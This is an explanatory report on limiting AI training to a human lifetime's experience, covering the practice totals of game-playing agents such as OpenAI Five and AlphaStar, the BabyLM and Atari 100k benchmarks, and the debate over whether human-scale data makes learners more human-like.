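# Limiting trained agents to a human lifetime's experience

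## What an experience budget is and why anyone would set one

An experience budget is a fixed limit on the data or interaction a machine-learning system may learn from, measured in units such as words of text, hours of play or simulator steps. This report covers human-scale budgets, which are of the same order of magnitude as what one person gets while learning the same thing. Some researchers already set such budgets in two fields. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, they give an agent about two hours with a video game. In language modelling, where a system learns to predict words in text, they give it roughly as many words as a child hears. Systems in both fields are ordinarily trained on far more.

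### The experience gap in game-playing agents

In 2018 and 2019 several companies built agents for commercial video games and matched them against professionals. These games run in real time, so a program could win just by clicking faster than any person can. OpenAI and DeepMind both took steps to keep their programs' speed near a human's, but they didn't limit how much the programs practiced.

OpenAI's program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the program chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games to none. By then it had played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten calendar months, according to OpenAI (2019), all of it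 self-play against current and older copies of itself. Some of those months were lost to restarts and reversals. Berner and colleagues count 180 days of actual training, which fits OpenAI's average of 250 years of play per day. Someone who had played Dota 2 for eight hours every day from its release in 2013 until that match would have had about two years of play.

All this practice seems to have decided the result. An earlier version, with about 10,000 years of practice, lost to professionals at The International, the game's main tournament, in 2018. OpenAI attributes the turnaround to training for longer, which used eight times as much compute. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one, but that figure overstates the improvement because the earlier version had learned on an older edition of the game.

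DeepMind's program AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and an army. It beat two professionals by five games to nil each. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives the program's average as about 280 actions a minute, with an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observing and acting. The professionals averaged 390 and 678 actions a minute, although rapid-fire hot-keys inflate the higher figure, and in bursts AlphaStar's effective rate sometimes exceeded both players'. Each agent had played for up to 200 years in 14 days. Oriol Vinyals and David Silver, two of AlphaStar's builders, later took questions from the public, and Vinyals said that the 200-year maximum came to about ten million games.

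In October, DeepMind (2019) announced a version with tighter limits, which it described as "the same kind of constraints that humans play under". These were chiefly a camera that the agent had to move to see the map and a stricter cap on how often it could act. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the details. The agent could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. It lagged about 110 milliseconds behind the game and decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. It placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

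Its practice had grown in the meantime. Each agent's training system processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days and used every step twice. If steps lay 370 milliseconds apart in training, as they did on average in play, then

$$\frac{50{,}000}{2} \times 0.37 \times 44 \text{ days} \approx 407{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 1{,}100 \text{ years}$$

of StarCraft per agent. That is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the version with the more human hands had over five times the practice of its predecessor. Before any of this the agents had learned to imitate a collection of 971,000 recorded human games, and at ten minutes a game those recordings alone run to about 18 years.

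The gap is sometimes smaller. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for the duelling mode of Blade & Soul on the equivalent of four years of play, which took two weeks. Those agents won 62% of their games against five professionals. The table converts the totals to a working day and to games, using the typical game lengths in each source.

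| System | Continuous play | The same at eight hours a day | Games, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 45,000 years | 135,000 years | 530 million |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 (most practised agent) | 200 years | 600 years | 10 million |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 (estimate, per agent) | 1,100 years | 3,300 years | 58 million |
| Blade & Soul agent, 2019 | 4 years | 12 years | 1 million |

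These figures are too old to show how laboratories train agents now. They are still useful because the people involved took unusual care over speed and published enough for readers to work out what they did.

### Seven kinds of fairness

Whether a program that has practised for 45,000 years is cheating depends on what counts as a fair match, and Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such contests. They settled their conditions with professional players and the game's publisher. The conditions cover the interface, the camera, the rate of action and the delays, but do not limit the amount of practice.

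Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, offer a fuller list. They distinguish seven ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be fair or unfair:

- **Input fairness:** both sides receive the game in the same form, for instance as pixels on a screen and not as a list of units with their health.
- **Output fairness:** both have the same actions to choose from, with the same speed, strength and precision.
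- **Experience fairness:** both have spent the same time playing the game, under the same conditions, and the same time on closely related games.
- **Knowledge fairness:** both have access to the same knowledge that others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings.
- **Compute fairness:** both have the same computational power, however one measures that in a brain.
- **Psychological fairness:** fear, joy and fatigue affect both alike.
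- **Common-sense fairness:** both know the same things about the rest of the world, for example that dragons are dangerous and coins worth having.

Delays and action limits address output fairness, but only partly. Canaan and colleagues cite the researcher Mike Cook's observation that an earlier version of OpenAI Five interrupted spells and coordinated its heroes' attacks in ways that looked impossible for people, even though its reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's.

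Experience fairness involves several questions, which can have different answers. One is how many hours each player has spent on the game, and the agents above had up to tens of thousands of times as many as any human. Another is the conditions they learned under. A human professional learns from other humans, with all their habits and bluffs, while OpenAI Five learned from copies of itself. A third is what each player brings from related games and everyday life, where the person has the advantage. A newcomer who sees a coin, a spider and a fire on the screen will try to collect the coin, attack the spider and avoid the fire, using knowledge from outside the game that works in many games. If a person and an untrained agent each get two hours with a game new to both, they have had equal time on the task, but the person has far more experience of the world. A budget can aim to equalize either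 time on the task or total experience, and these aims can require different limits.

One objection to an experience budget is that practice shouldn't be treated as a matter of fairness. Canaan and colleagues point out that sport between humans openly regulates input and output, with weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treats most other differences as part of a player's skill. A champion doesn't lose her title for training harder than her rivals, so a program's training arguably shouldn't count against it either. The best answer seems to be that a lifespan keeps human practice within narrow bounds.

 

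No professional can have a hundred times another's practice, so a title is still some evidence of how well its holder learns and plays. A result is much weaker evidence of that when one side has had about 20,000 times as much practice as the other.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a contest between a person and a program cannot be completely fair, because only a system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human", with a full history of human-like experiences, could satisfy all seven conditions. They don't dismiss such contests as worthless. Each kind of fairness comes in degrees, and not every kind matters in every game. Narrow questions also require fewer conditions. To test whether a program learns Dota as quickly as a person, for example, a researcher has to equalise practice but not fear or fatigue.

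### How much experience a person gets

For Atari games, the amount of human practice is small and fairly definite. The tester whose scores are the usual human reference practiced each game for about two hours, in addition to having a lifetime of experience seeing and handling things.

The figure for language is much less definite, because nobody has recorded every word that one person hears between birth and adulthood, so totals are extrapolated from samples. A common estimate is under 100 million words by about age 13, or at most about 21,000 words a day. The amount varies widely between children. Estimates of speech addressed to a child range from about 2,000 to as many as 50,000 words a day, which over 13 years would total between 9 million and 240 million words, not counting what the child overhears.

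For older learners, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) uses a figure of about 350 million words by college age, taken from earlier work by Levy and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 100 million words by age 13. To reach 350 million by age 20, a person would have to take in about 98,000 words a day, equivalent to six and a half hours of daily reading at 250 words a minute. The two figures more probably come from different ways of counting. Either is good enough to fix an order of magnitude, but not to support a claim that a model has had exactly as many words as a child.

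The unit used to measure experience is also a problem. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Houghton and colleagues count about 150 million tokens in a corpus limited to 100 million words. They warn that comparing a model's tokens with a person's may mislead, since people encounter language in a rich setting and the model gets only the text.

### What the two benchmarks cap

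Atari 100k limits an agent to 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari 2600 games, with each step holding one action for four frames. That makes 400,000 frames per game, or about 1 hour 51 minutes at the console's 60 frames a second, close to the human tester's two hours. The cap limits new interaction with the game, not how often the agent may retrain on stored play.

Researchers report the results as a human-normalised score:

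$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Suppose random button-pressing earns 200 points in a game and the human tester earns 1,200. An agent with 700 points has a normalised score of 0.5, and an agent with 2,200 points has a score of 2. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it matches the tester. The tester was not a world champion, so reaching "human level" on Atari is a much weaker result than beating the best Dota team in the world.

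The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits how much text a language model can train on. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes two main text-only tracks, Strict, which allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small, which allows 10 million. A child who heard 21,000 words a day would hear 10 million in about sixteen months. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* puts the training text of a typical language model at more than a trillion words, at least 10,000 times the Strict limit. The 2025 rules also limit how many times a model can train on the same text.

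Entrants may assemble their own data or use a corpus from the organisers. The 100-million-word version of that corpus contains about 29 million words of child-directed speech, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film and television subtitles and 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation. The amount of language is comparable to what a person experiences, but the content is only partly similar, since few young children hear encyclopaedia articles.

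### Human-level and human-like

A human-normalised score of 1 shows how much an agent achieved, but not whether it went about it as a person would. From here on, human-likeness means matching people in errors, order of learning and generalisation, as well as in score. For example, many children learning English say "went", then go through a period of saying "goed", and then return to "went". A model that ends up with every past tense right is at human level on that test, but if it never produced anything like "goed" on the way, it differs from children in both its errors and its order of learning.

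Some of BabyLM's tests are designed to separate the two ideas. In one, the model has to form the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed", which could be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", with no correct answer. Charpentier and colleagues compare the model's probabilities with the choices people made, so a model can do well only by agreeing with people and cannot outperform them. Another test compares the point in training at which a model learns a word with the age at which children acquire it. A third uses surprisal, the negative log probability that a model gives a word in its context, and checks whether readers spend longer on words with high surprisal.

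The definition of "human-like" should not include a small experience budget, because whether capped learners are more human-like should be tested empirically. AlphaStar trained on recorded human games and had up to 200 years of practice, yet an opponent who lost to it five times remarked on its "very human style of gameplay". That is only one opponent's impression, not a measurement.

### Three purposes of a cap

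People can want an experience budget for quite different reasons, and a budget that works for one of them may be useless for another.

One purpose of an experience budget is to make comparisons fair. If an agent and a person have each had two hours of practice at a game, the agent cannot have won because it practiced more. The agent need not play like a person, but both must really have had the same amount of experience. This is hard to arrange because a player may also draw on common sense and experience with related games.

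A second purpose is to model human learning better. Charpentier and colleagues note that language-model research is often dismissed as irrelevant to the study of mind, because the models need orders of magnitude more words than a person hears in a lifetime. A human-scale budget answers part of that complaint. If a model learns a rule of grammar from 100 million words, that much text is enough for at least one kind of learner. Whether it is also enough for a child depends on inductive bias, which is what a learner favours before seeing the data, and a child's may be very different from the model's. Researchers with this purpose therefore want a model that resembles a human learner, and a good score alone does not show that.

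The remaining reason someone might cap a system's experience is to keep its abilities near the human range, on the thought that no one becomes superhuman on a human amount of practice. OpenAI Five gives this idea some support, since it lost with 10,000 years of practice and won with 45,000. But the cap limits abilities only as long as learners stay inefficient. Researchers are working hard to raise sample efficiency, which is how much a learner achieves per unit of data or interaction. OpenAI named reducing the need for experience as a next challenge for reinforcement learning, and BabyLM exists in part to encourage the same thing for text. If a BabyLM entrant found a way to get twice as much out of 100 million words, the organisers would welcome it, but a cap of 100 million words would then be a weaker limit on what a system can do.

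## The case that human-sized training makes a learner more human

Some linguists and cognitive scientists hold that we will learn more about people from a learner with a human amount of experience than from the same learner with thousands of times as much, and that it may also resemble people more. They worry that a system with too much experience picks up knowledge and expectations that no person has time to acquire. Most proponents of human-scale training work on language, and they are not independent of one another. Tal Linzen and Alex Warstadt each made the case early on, and both later helped organise the BabyLM Challenge and write the fullest recent statement of the view.

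### What benchmarks reward when nobody counts the data

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, describes how his field ranked language models. Developers trained a model to fill in missing words in a corpus of any size, trained it further on examples of a task, and tested it on more examples from the same source. The rankings did not account for the size of the corpus. Between October 2018 and October 2019, leading models' training corpora grew from 3.3 billion words for Google's BERT to about 130 billion for its successor, T5. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, T5 scored 88.9%, more than 20 points above BERT and close to the 89.8% scored by untrained human annotators. Linzen attributes the improvement mainly to scale, because the two models have similar designs.

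He argued that no one knew whether designs like these could work well without orders of magnitude more data than a person gets. A design that learned a great deal from a few dozen million words would still rank low, so developers would have little reason to pursue it. He proposed training every model on one standard corpus, with separate rankings for smaller and smaller portions of it, some under 100 million words.

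A model can also score well in very unhuman ways. One version of BERT learned to judge whether one sentence implies another and did well on the standard test, but it was likely to judge that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective". It had learned patterns that held in that data set and made little use of word order. Linzen expects that people would start from syntax and be hard to dissuade from using it. He attributes this to strong inductive biases, which probably come from a mixture of innate building blocks and experience with many kinds of problem.

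On this account, limiting the training data changes which model designs perform best, and the hope is that those designs will have human-like biases. A small corpus does not by itself make a given model more human, and a design might learn efficiently from little text in a way that is nothing like a person's. Linzen therefore wanted, in addition to smaller corpora, tests that experts write so that shortcuts fail, with no training on examples from the same source.

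### Removing an advantage that people lack

In the 13th century, the Emperor Frederick II had children raised without hearing any language to find out which one they would speak. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) opens with this story because researchers can run deprivation experiments on language models without harming anyone. They can withhold some kind of input from a model and see what it still learns.

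Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a child must hear sentences with three nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", to notice that "where the girl live" is wrong. The researcher deletes every such sentence from the training text, trains the model, and checks whether it still gives "lives" a higher probability than "live". If it does, the model did not need those sentences, but whether we can conclude the same about a child depends on what else the model learned from.

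| | The model succeeds | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no advantage over a child | A child could learn it too | Unclear: it may have lacked something children have |
| The model has every advantage a child has, or more | Unclear: the extra advantages may explain it | A child could not learn it either |

Two of the four outcomes are informative, but only one is within practical reach. Nobody can yet give a model everything a child has, including a body, conversation partners and tone of voice, so failures are hard to interpret. Removing a model's advantages over a child is much easier, at least approximately, and extra text is among the easiest to remove. This is why Warstadt and Bowman called for competitions with strict upper limits on training data.

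Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, apply this reasoning to an old dispute in linguistics. Nativists hold that the speech children hear fits many possible grammars, so children must reach the right one through inborn preferences. A model that reached it without such preferences would be evidence against this view. But a model trained on thousands of times more sentences than a child hears may have met many decisive examples that the child never does, so its success would show nothing about children. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that a model should see, at a minimum, no more examples of the construction in question than a child typically does, which is stricter than a limit on total words. They add that text scraped from the web may well include linguistics textbooks, which contain the sentences the nativist argument relies on.

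The amount of text is only half of the condition, because a learner's starting point can also be an advantage. Warstadt and Bowman define the innate advantage of a learner $L$ as

$$A(L, H^*) = \sum_{e \,:\, L(e) \in H^*} P(e)$$

Here $e$ is a possible learning environment, such as one child's upbringing, $P(e)$ is its probability, $L(e)$ is the grammar the learner arrives at in it, and $H^*$ is the set of grammars that would pass for a native speaker's. If a learner would end up with one of these grammars in 60% of typical upbringings, its innate advantage is 0.6. A model's success carries over to children only if its innate advantage is no higher than a child's. Nobody can measure either advantage in practice. Warstadt and Bowman rely on the judgement that a human infant favours workable grammars more than an untrained network does, which is plausible but unproven.

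This argument is the most developed of the three, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the view as a whole. Limiting a model to a human amount of experience makes it better evidence about people without making it more like them, since it may still learn in a way that no child does.

### A model that has read too much

Psychologists who study reading often assume that the effort a word takes rises linearly with its surprisal, which is higher the less expected the word is. They cannot observe a reader's own probabilities directly, so they use a language model's instead. This works only if the model assigns low probability to the same words that a reader finds unlikely.

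If a reader would give a rare surname one chance in 1,024 of coming next, its surprisal is 10 bits, and the reader should slow down. A model that has seen the passage many times might give the same name one chance in two, or 1 bit, and so predict that the reader will not slow down. Such large differences in exposure are realistic. Someone who has heard 100 million words has encountered a word that occurs once in 50 million about twice. Meta's Llama 3, which trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, would have encountered it well over 100,000 times.

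Wilcox and colleagues report that language models' predictions seem to become less like people's as the models and their training corpora grow. Large models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, which people rarely do unless they have deliberately memorized them. Many recent large models also predict people's reading times less well than smaller ones do, possibly because the larger models are better than people at guessing rare words.

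However, capping the amount of text may not be enough to fix this. Wilcox and colleagues think the misfit probably comes from large models and large corpora together. If model size causes much of the misfit, a large model could memorise a small corpus and still assign high probability to words that people don't expect.

### Strategies that take more than a lifetime

The third argument concerns agents, and its nearest source is a comparison of people and machines on the Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, while collecting fish and avoiding bears and birds. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, looked at how DeepMind's game-playing network DQN learned it. DQN had about 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times the human tester's two hours, and went back over each frame about eight more times.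 It scored less than 10% of what the tester did. An improved version eventually reached 83%, but its learning curve was very slow:

| Hours of play | Share of the human tester's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 3.5% (random play gets about 1.5%) |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |

Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video, then matched or beat the tester's average within 20 minutes of practice. Lake and colleagues infer that people and these networks may learn different kinds of knowledge, learn by different mechanisms, or both. They add that a person who knows Frostbite can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once, while the network would need retraining.

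They propose building in ingredients of human thought, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. The argument for capping agents' experience is different. If practice on an inhuman scale produces a different kind of knowledge, an agent may learn things that no one could learn from a human amount of practice, and a cap would prevent that.

Suppose a situation comes up once in every $r$ hours of play, and a learner must meet it $k$ times to handle it well. The learner then needs $k \times r$ hours. A devoted Dota 2 player with two years of continuous play has about 17,500 hours. If that player needs 100 encounters, the rarest situation they can master comes up every 175 hours. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years, or about 394 million hours. Even if it needed 10,000 encounters, it could master situations that arise once in 39,000 hours, which the human player would more likely than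 not never see. The encounter counts are invented, but the gap in hours is so large that the conclusion hardly depends on them.

This argument turns a scientific method into a constraint on agents. Warstadt and Bowman treat a cap as a condition on an experiment. If the model had no advantage over a child, then a child could learn what it learned. The same reasoning would limit an agent's conduct to what a person could have learned to do, provided the agent had no advantage over a person. This is an inference from their work that the language researchers do not make themselves. Wilcox and colleagues extend their case only to networks "intended to model human cognition", which excludes a program built to win. Lake and colleagues likewise say that their article has little bearing on AI that does not try to emulate people.

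The inference is also shakier than the original. It holds only if the agent has no other advantage over people, such as better memory, greater precision or more chances to revisit old experience. People could learn many more ways of playing than they actually use, so an agent could play in a way that a person could learn and still play very strangely. Frostbite shows that DQN learns differently from people, but it isn't an example of a strategy that only superhuman practice can reach, because DQN was still far worse than a person after 924 hours. It remains a reasonable guess that such strategies exist.

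### What the holders do not claim

Nobody in this group says that a cap has already produced a human-like learner. When Warstadt and Bowman wrote, models trained on 100 million words came within two percentage points of human accuracy on at most two of twelve areas of English grammar. Wilcox and colleagues report much better results from the BabyLM competition but grant that the models do not yet achieve them through cognitively plausible mechanisms. The 2023 winner, for example, went through its corpus more than 450 times. Wilcox and colleagues want human-scale models alongside large ones, and they note that every model in the competition learned from English.

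Warstadt and Bowman are also careful about the nativist dispute. If a model learns a rule without an inborn preference for it, the preference is unnecessary, but children may still have it. Warstadt and Bowman note that being born with useful knowledge would spare a child the work of acquiring it. They also accept that two systems can behave alike in some respects and work quite differently inside, although each further similarity makes a shared mechanism more likely.

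Other researchers who use language models to study language don't think the work requires a cap. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier defence of such work. They argue that even large models can generate hypotheses about how a brain might represent grammar. They accept that excessive size is a present limitation of the research but reject the assumption that it is a limitation in principle. They also call for studies of data size and of the order in which models learn.

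### What the view predicts

If excess experience makes a learner less human, human-likeness should rise with training, peak near the amount of experience a human gets, and then fall, even while scores continue to improve. Only the fall would be evidence for the view, because everyone expects a model with almost no training to become more human-like as it learns. If likeness kept rising well past 100 million words, or levelled off and stayed there, that would be evidence against the view.

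The position of the peak is less certain. A learner that needs ten times as much text as a child to reach the same grammar might be most human-like at a billion words. Linzen hopes that a cap will favour designs with human-like biases. This suggests a further test, which is whether the peak moves towards the human budget as designs become more efficient, as it should if Linzen is right.

The other prediction is that capped learners will make human errors in a human order. For the order of word learning, Warstadt and Bowman point to databases in which parents report the words their children know. They also describe a test of how a model generalises. The model learns to sort sentences from examples that fit two rules equally well, such as "the main verb ends in -ing" and "the word *the* comes before the word *a*". "The boy who hugged a cat is sneezing" satisfies both. The researcher then presents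 "A boy who hugged the cat is sneezing", which satisfies only the verb rule, to see which rule the model has adopted. A learner that generalises as people do should favour the grammatical rule.

In games, the corresponding evidence would be the order in which an agent works things out. Lake and colleagues expect a newcomer to Frostbite to discover in small steps that jumping on a floe changes its colour, that the change adds a piece to the igloo, and that birds are bad and fish are good. They mention that a beginner may at first mistake the fish for a danger. A capped agent should make mistakes of that kind, and more of them than the same agent makes with hundreds of hours of play.

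## The case that a cap removes knowledge and leaves the difference

A beginner at the video game Frostbite who thinks the fish are dangerous is guessing from what she knows about animals. An agent that starts from random settings knows nothing about animals, so it has no reason to make that mistake, however little it has practised. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that people learn quickly because of what they bring to a task, and that two learners who bring different things will learn different things from the same experience. On this view, limiting a machine's experience removes knowledge it would have gained but doesn't change how it differed from people at the start.

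### What animals have before they learn

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes the biological case in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). He begins with a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many answers. Many researchers infer that children must have a better learning algorithm that needs no labels, but Zador doubts that this is the whole explanation, because many animals manage with far less learning time than a child has. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

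Zador concludes that much of what animals do comes from inherited wiring. He describes an outer loop, in which evolution shapes the wiring over hundreds of millions of years, and an inner loop nested within it, in which one animal learns during its life. A network that starts from random settings has to learn what both loops supply. Giving it a human lifetime's data matches the inner loop but leaves out the outer one. If Zador is right, a machine and an animal given identical input should still differ. Some experimenters have tested this prediction directly.

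The inheritance cannot be very detailed. By Zador's figures, a list of every connection in a human brain would take about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. The genome holds about a gigabyte at most, which is several hundred thousand times too little. The genome must therefore carry general rules for wiring a brain, a restriction he calls the genomic bottleneck. Young rats, for example, are born with a tendency to make mental maps and start to form one the first time they explore outside the nest, but each map's content comes from experience.

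Zador suggests that language may work the same way, with inborn circuits that help a child quickly learn whichever language she hears. This part of his argument is the least well supported. The examples of burrows and spiders show that animals inherit behaviour, but they are little evidence of how much grammar a child inherits, and Zador notes that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. The bottleneck is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a human-like learner, because if everything people inherit fits into a gigabyte, giving a machine something equivalent may not be hopeless.

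### An upbringing needs something to work on

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) makes a similar point about upbringing. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, takes his title from a television story. A spaceship captain finds the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise, pries it off and takes it to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks people forget the machinery of the mind because it is hidden and always there, while the levers are visible and keep changing.

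Yudkowsky has in mind the proposal to make an AI kind by giving it kind parents. Children respond to kindness because they have inherited machinery for doing so, and a response that depends on circumstances takes more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and grow fur in response. Someone who sees only the cold and the fur may think the cold alone explains the fur. To show that upbringing depends on what is being raised, Yudkowsky invites readers to try raising a fish as a Mormon. He also points to creole languages, where children who grow up hearing a mixture of pseudo-languages without a consistent grammar end up speaking a language that has one, so they cannot simply be copying what they hear.

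A child-sized body of text looks like a lever in this sense. It is enough for a learner with a child's brain, but the amount alone gives us no reason to expect the same result from a different learner. This extends the essay, which is about upbringing rather than quantities of data. Yudkowsky also assumed that programmers would have to write an AI's responses line by line. Networks now learn many responses from data, so they can acquire machinery they lack at the start. But a network that has to learn what a child inherits needs extra data, which a cap rules out.

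### Why less data makes the starting point matter more

English speakers turn "The dog is barking" into "Is the dog barking?" A learner could explain this with a linear rule, which moves the first "is" to the front, or a structural rule, which moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules fit most of the questions a child hears. But for "The dog that is hungry is barking", the structural rule gives the correct question, "Is the dog that is hungry barking?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that hungry is barking?"

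Suppose that a child starts out 90% confident in the structural rule and a machine starts out 10% confident in it, and that both put the rest of their confidence in the linear rule. These starting probabilities are their priors. The numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule tells us exactly how each learner should change its mind after $k$ sentences that distinguish the rules:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \lambda^k$$

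The likelihood ratio $\lambda$ is how many times more probable a sentence is if the structural rule is right than if the linear one is. An ambiguous sentence such as "Is the dog barking?" has a ratio of 1, so even a million of them would not change either learner's odds. If each sentence that favors the structural rule has a ratio of 20, one of them raises the child's odds from 9 to 180 and the machine's from 1/9 to about 2.2. The table converts the odds back to probabilities.

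| Telling sentences | Child's confidence in the structural rule | Machine's confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A cap on words limits how many telling sentences a learner meets. Suppose such sentences are scattered at random, averaging one in every 50 million words. A learner with 100 million words, BabyLM's larger allowance, will meet two on average, though about 14% of these learners will meet none. With the smaller allowance of 10 million words, about 82% will meet none, which leaves the child at its prior of 0.9 and the machine at its prior of 0.1. A model that reads a trillion words will meet about 20,000, so its prior will hardly matter.

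Equal evidence also never removes the machine's handicap. The child's odds start out 81 times as high as the machine's, and each sentence they share multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio never changes. The machine would need about one and a half extra telling sentences to match the child's confidence, which an equal budget doesn't allow.

The example assumes that both learners follow Bayes' rule, which networks at best approximate. It also assumes that they consider the same two rules and give each a nonzero probability, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. They have to agree on how strongly each sentence favors one rule over the other, and a machine that cannot tell a main clause from a relative clause would miss the evidence in the sentence about the hungry dog. Finally, the sentences must be independent pieces of evidence, so reading the same picture book three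 times does not provide three times the evidence.

Even under these assumptions, a tighter cap does not always leave two learners further apart. If their priors are 0.5 and 0.01, the first telling sentence raises them to 0.95 and 0.17. This widens the gap, which starts to narrow only with the second telling sentence. If the language contains no telling sentences, the cap makes no difference, because the priors determine the outcome however much text the learners read.

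Researchers have also studied chains of learners in which each learns a language from a limited sample passed on by the one before. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier Bayesian models of such chains, in which the original data lost their influence over the generations and the learners' prior alone determined which languages appeared.

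### What happens when people can't use what they know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people's speed at a new game depends on what they already know. The researchers built a browser game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game to hide various clues, keeping the layout, rules and shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 players who had not seen any other. They told the players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, without saying what the goal was, and allowed them 30 minutes.

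| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for things that kill | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Patterns that hide where the figure can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same patterns, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
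| All knowledge about objects disguised at once | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. In the last version, people wandered almost at random. Many gave up before finishing, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how hard that version was.

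These results could be because the redrawn games were harder to see, not because they hid familiar things. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning agent with a built-in drive to explore on similar disguises. They used a smaller game because the full one was beyond the agents of the time. The agent did about as well as before when they hid what the objects were, which things were objects, or where it could walk. It slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its network, which is designed to treat the same pattern alike wherever it appears on the screen, so the supposedly blank agent had one prior of its own. The agent's averages cover only runs in which it finished the game.

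In the smaller game, forty people finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 key presses, and another forty finished a disguised version in about 6,500. The agent took about four million for each. The disguise roughly doubled the number of presses people needed, but the agent still needed about 600 times as many. People playing the disguised version kept a good deal of other knowledge, such as that things fall down and that games have goals, and they may also learn better from each attempt. The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal to people, but not that it accounts for the whole difference between them and the agent.

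Not all of this knowledge is inborn. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies expect objects to hold together by about two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only towards the age of two. Adults therefore come to a game with some knowledge from earlier experience. A machine could perhaps learn some of it in the same way, but capping its practice at the game cannot supply that knowledge.

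In one last game, people's prior knowledge hurt their performance. The screen showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden elsewhere. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. An agent would need something like the same assumption to make their mistake, however much experience it was allowed.

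### Who chose the model's prior?

A researcher who trains a model on a child's amount of text also makes choices that affect the model's prior. Cotterell objected to this in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (July 2026), where he criticized the theory that reading effort rises linearly with surprisal. He shows that, under mild conditions, one can construct a language model to fit any pattern of effort. The model gives each word a probability proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the effort the word takes in its context. The word's surprisal is then $d$ plus a constant for that context, so the theory fits perfectly. The theory therefore makes a prediction only if researchers choose the language model for reasons that don't depend on the reading data.

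Cotterell sees two problems with the idea that training on the kind of text a child hears provides such a reason. The first concerns the amount of text. With unlimited text, a flexible enough model would approach the text's true distribution, so the researcher's choice of design would matter much less. With a realistic amount for a child, the model is "dominated by its inductive bias", which for him includes its architecture, training procedure and initial settings. Researchers would then have to defend these choices as claims about the human mind, and he complains that most papers on surprisal don't argue for the relevance of their models at all. The second problem is that what children hear may be a poor guide to how adults process language.

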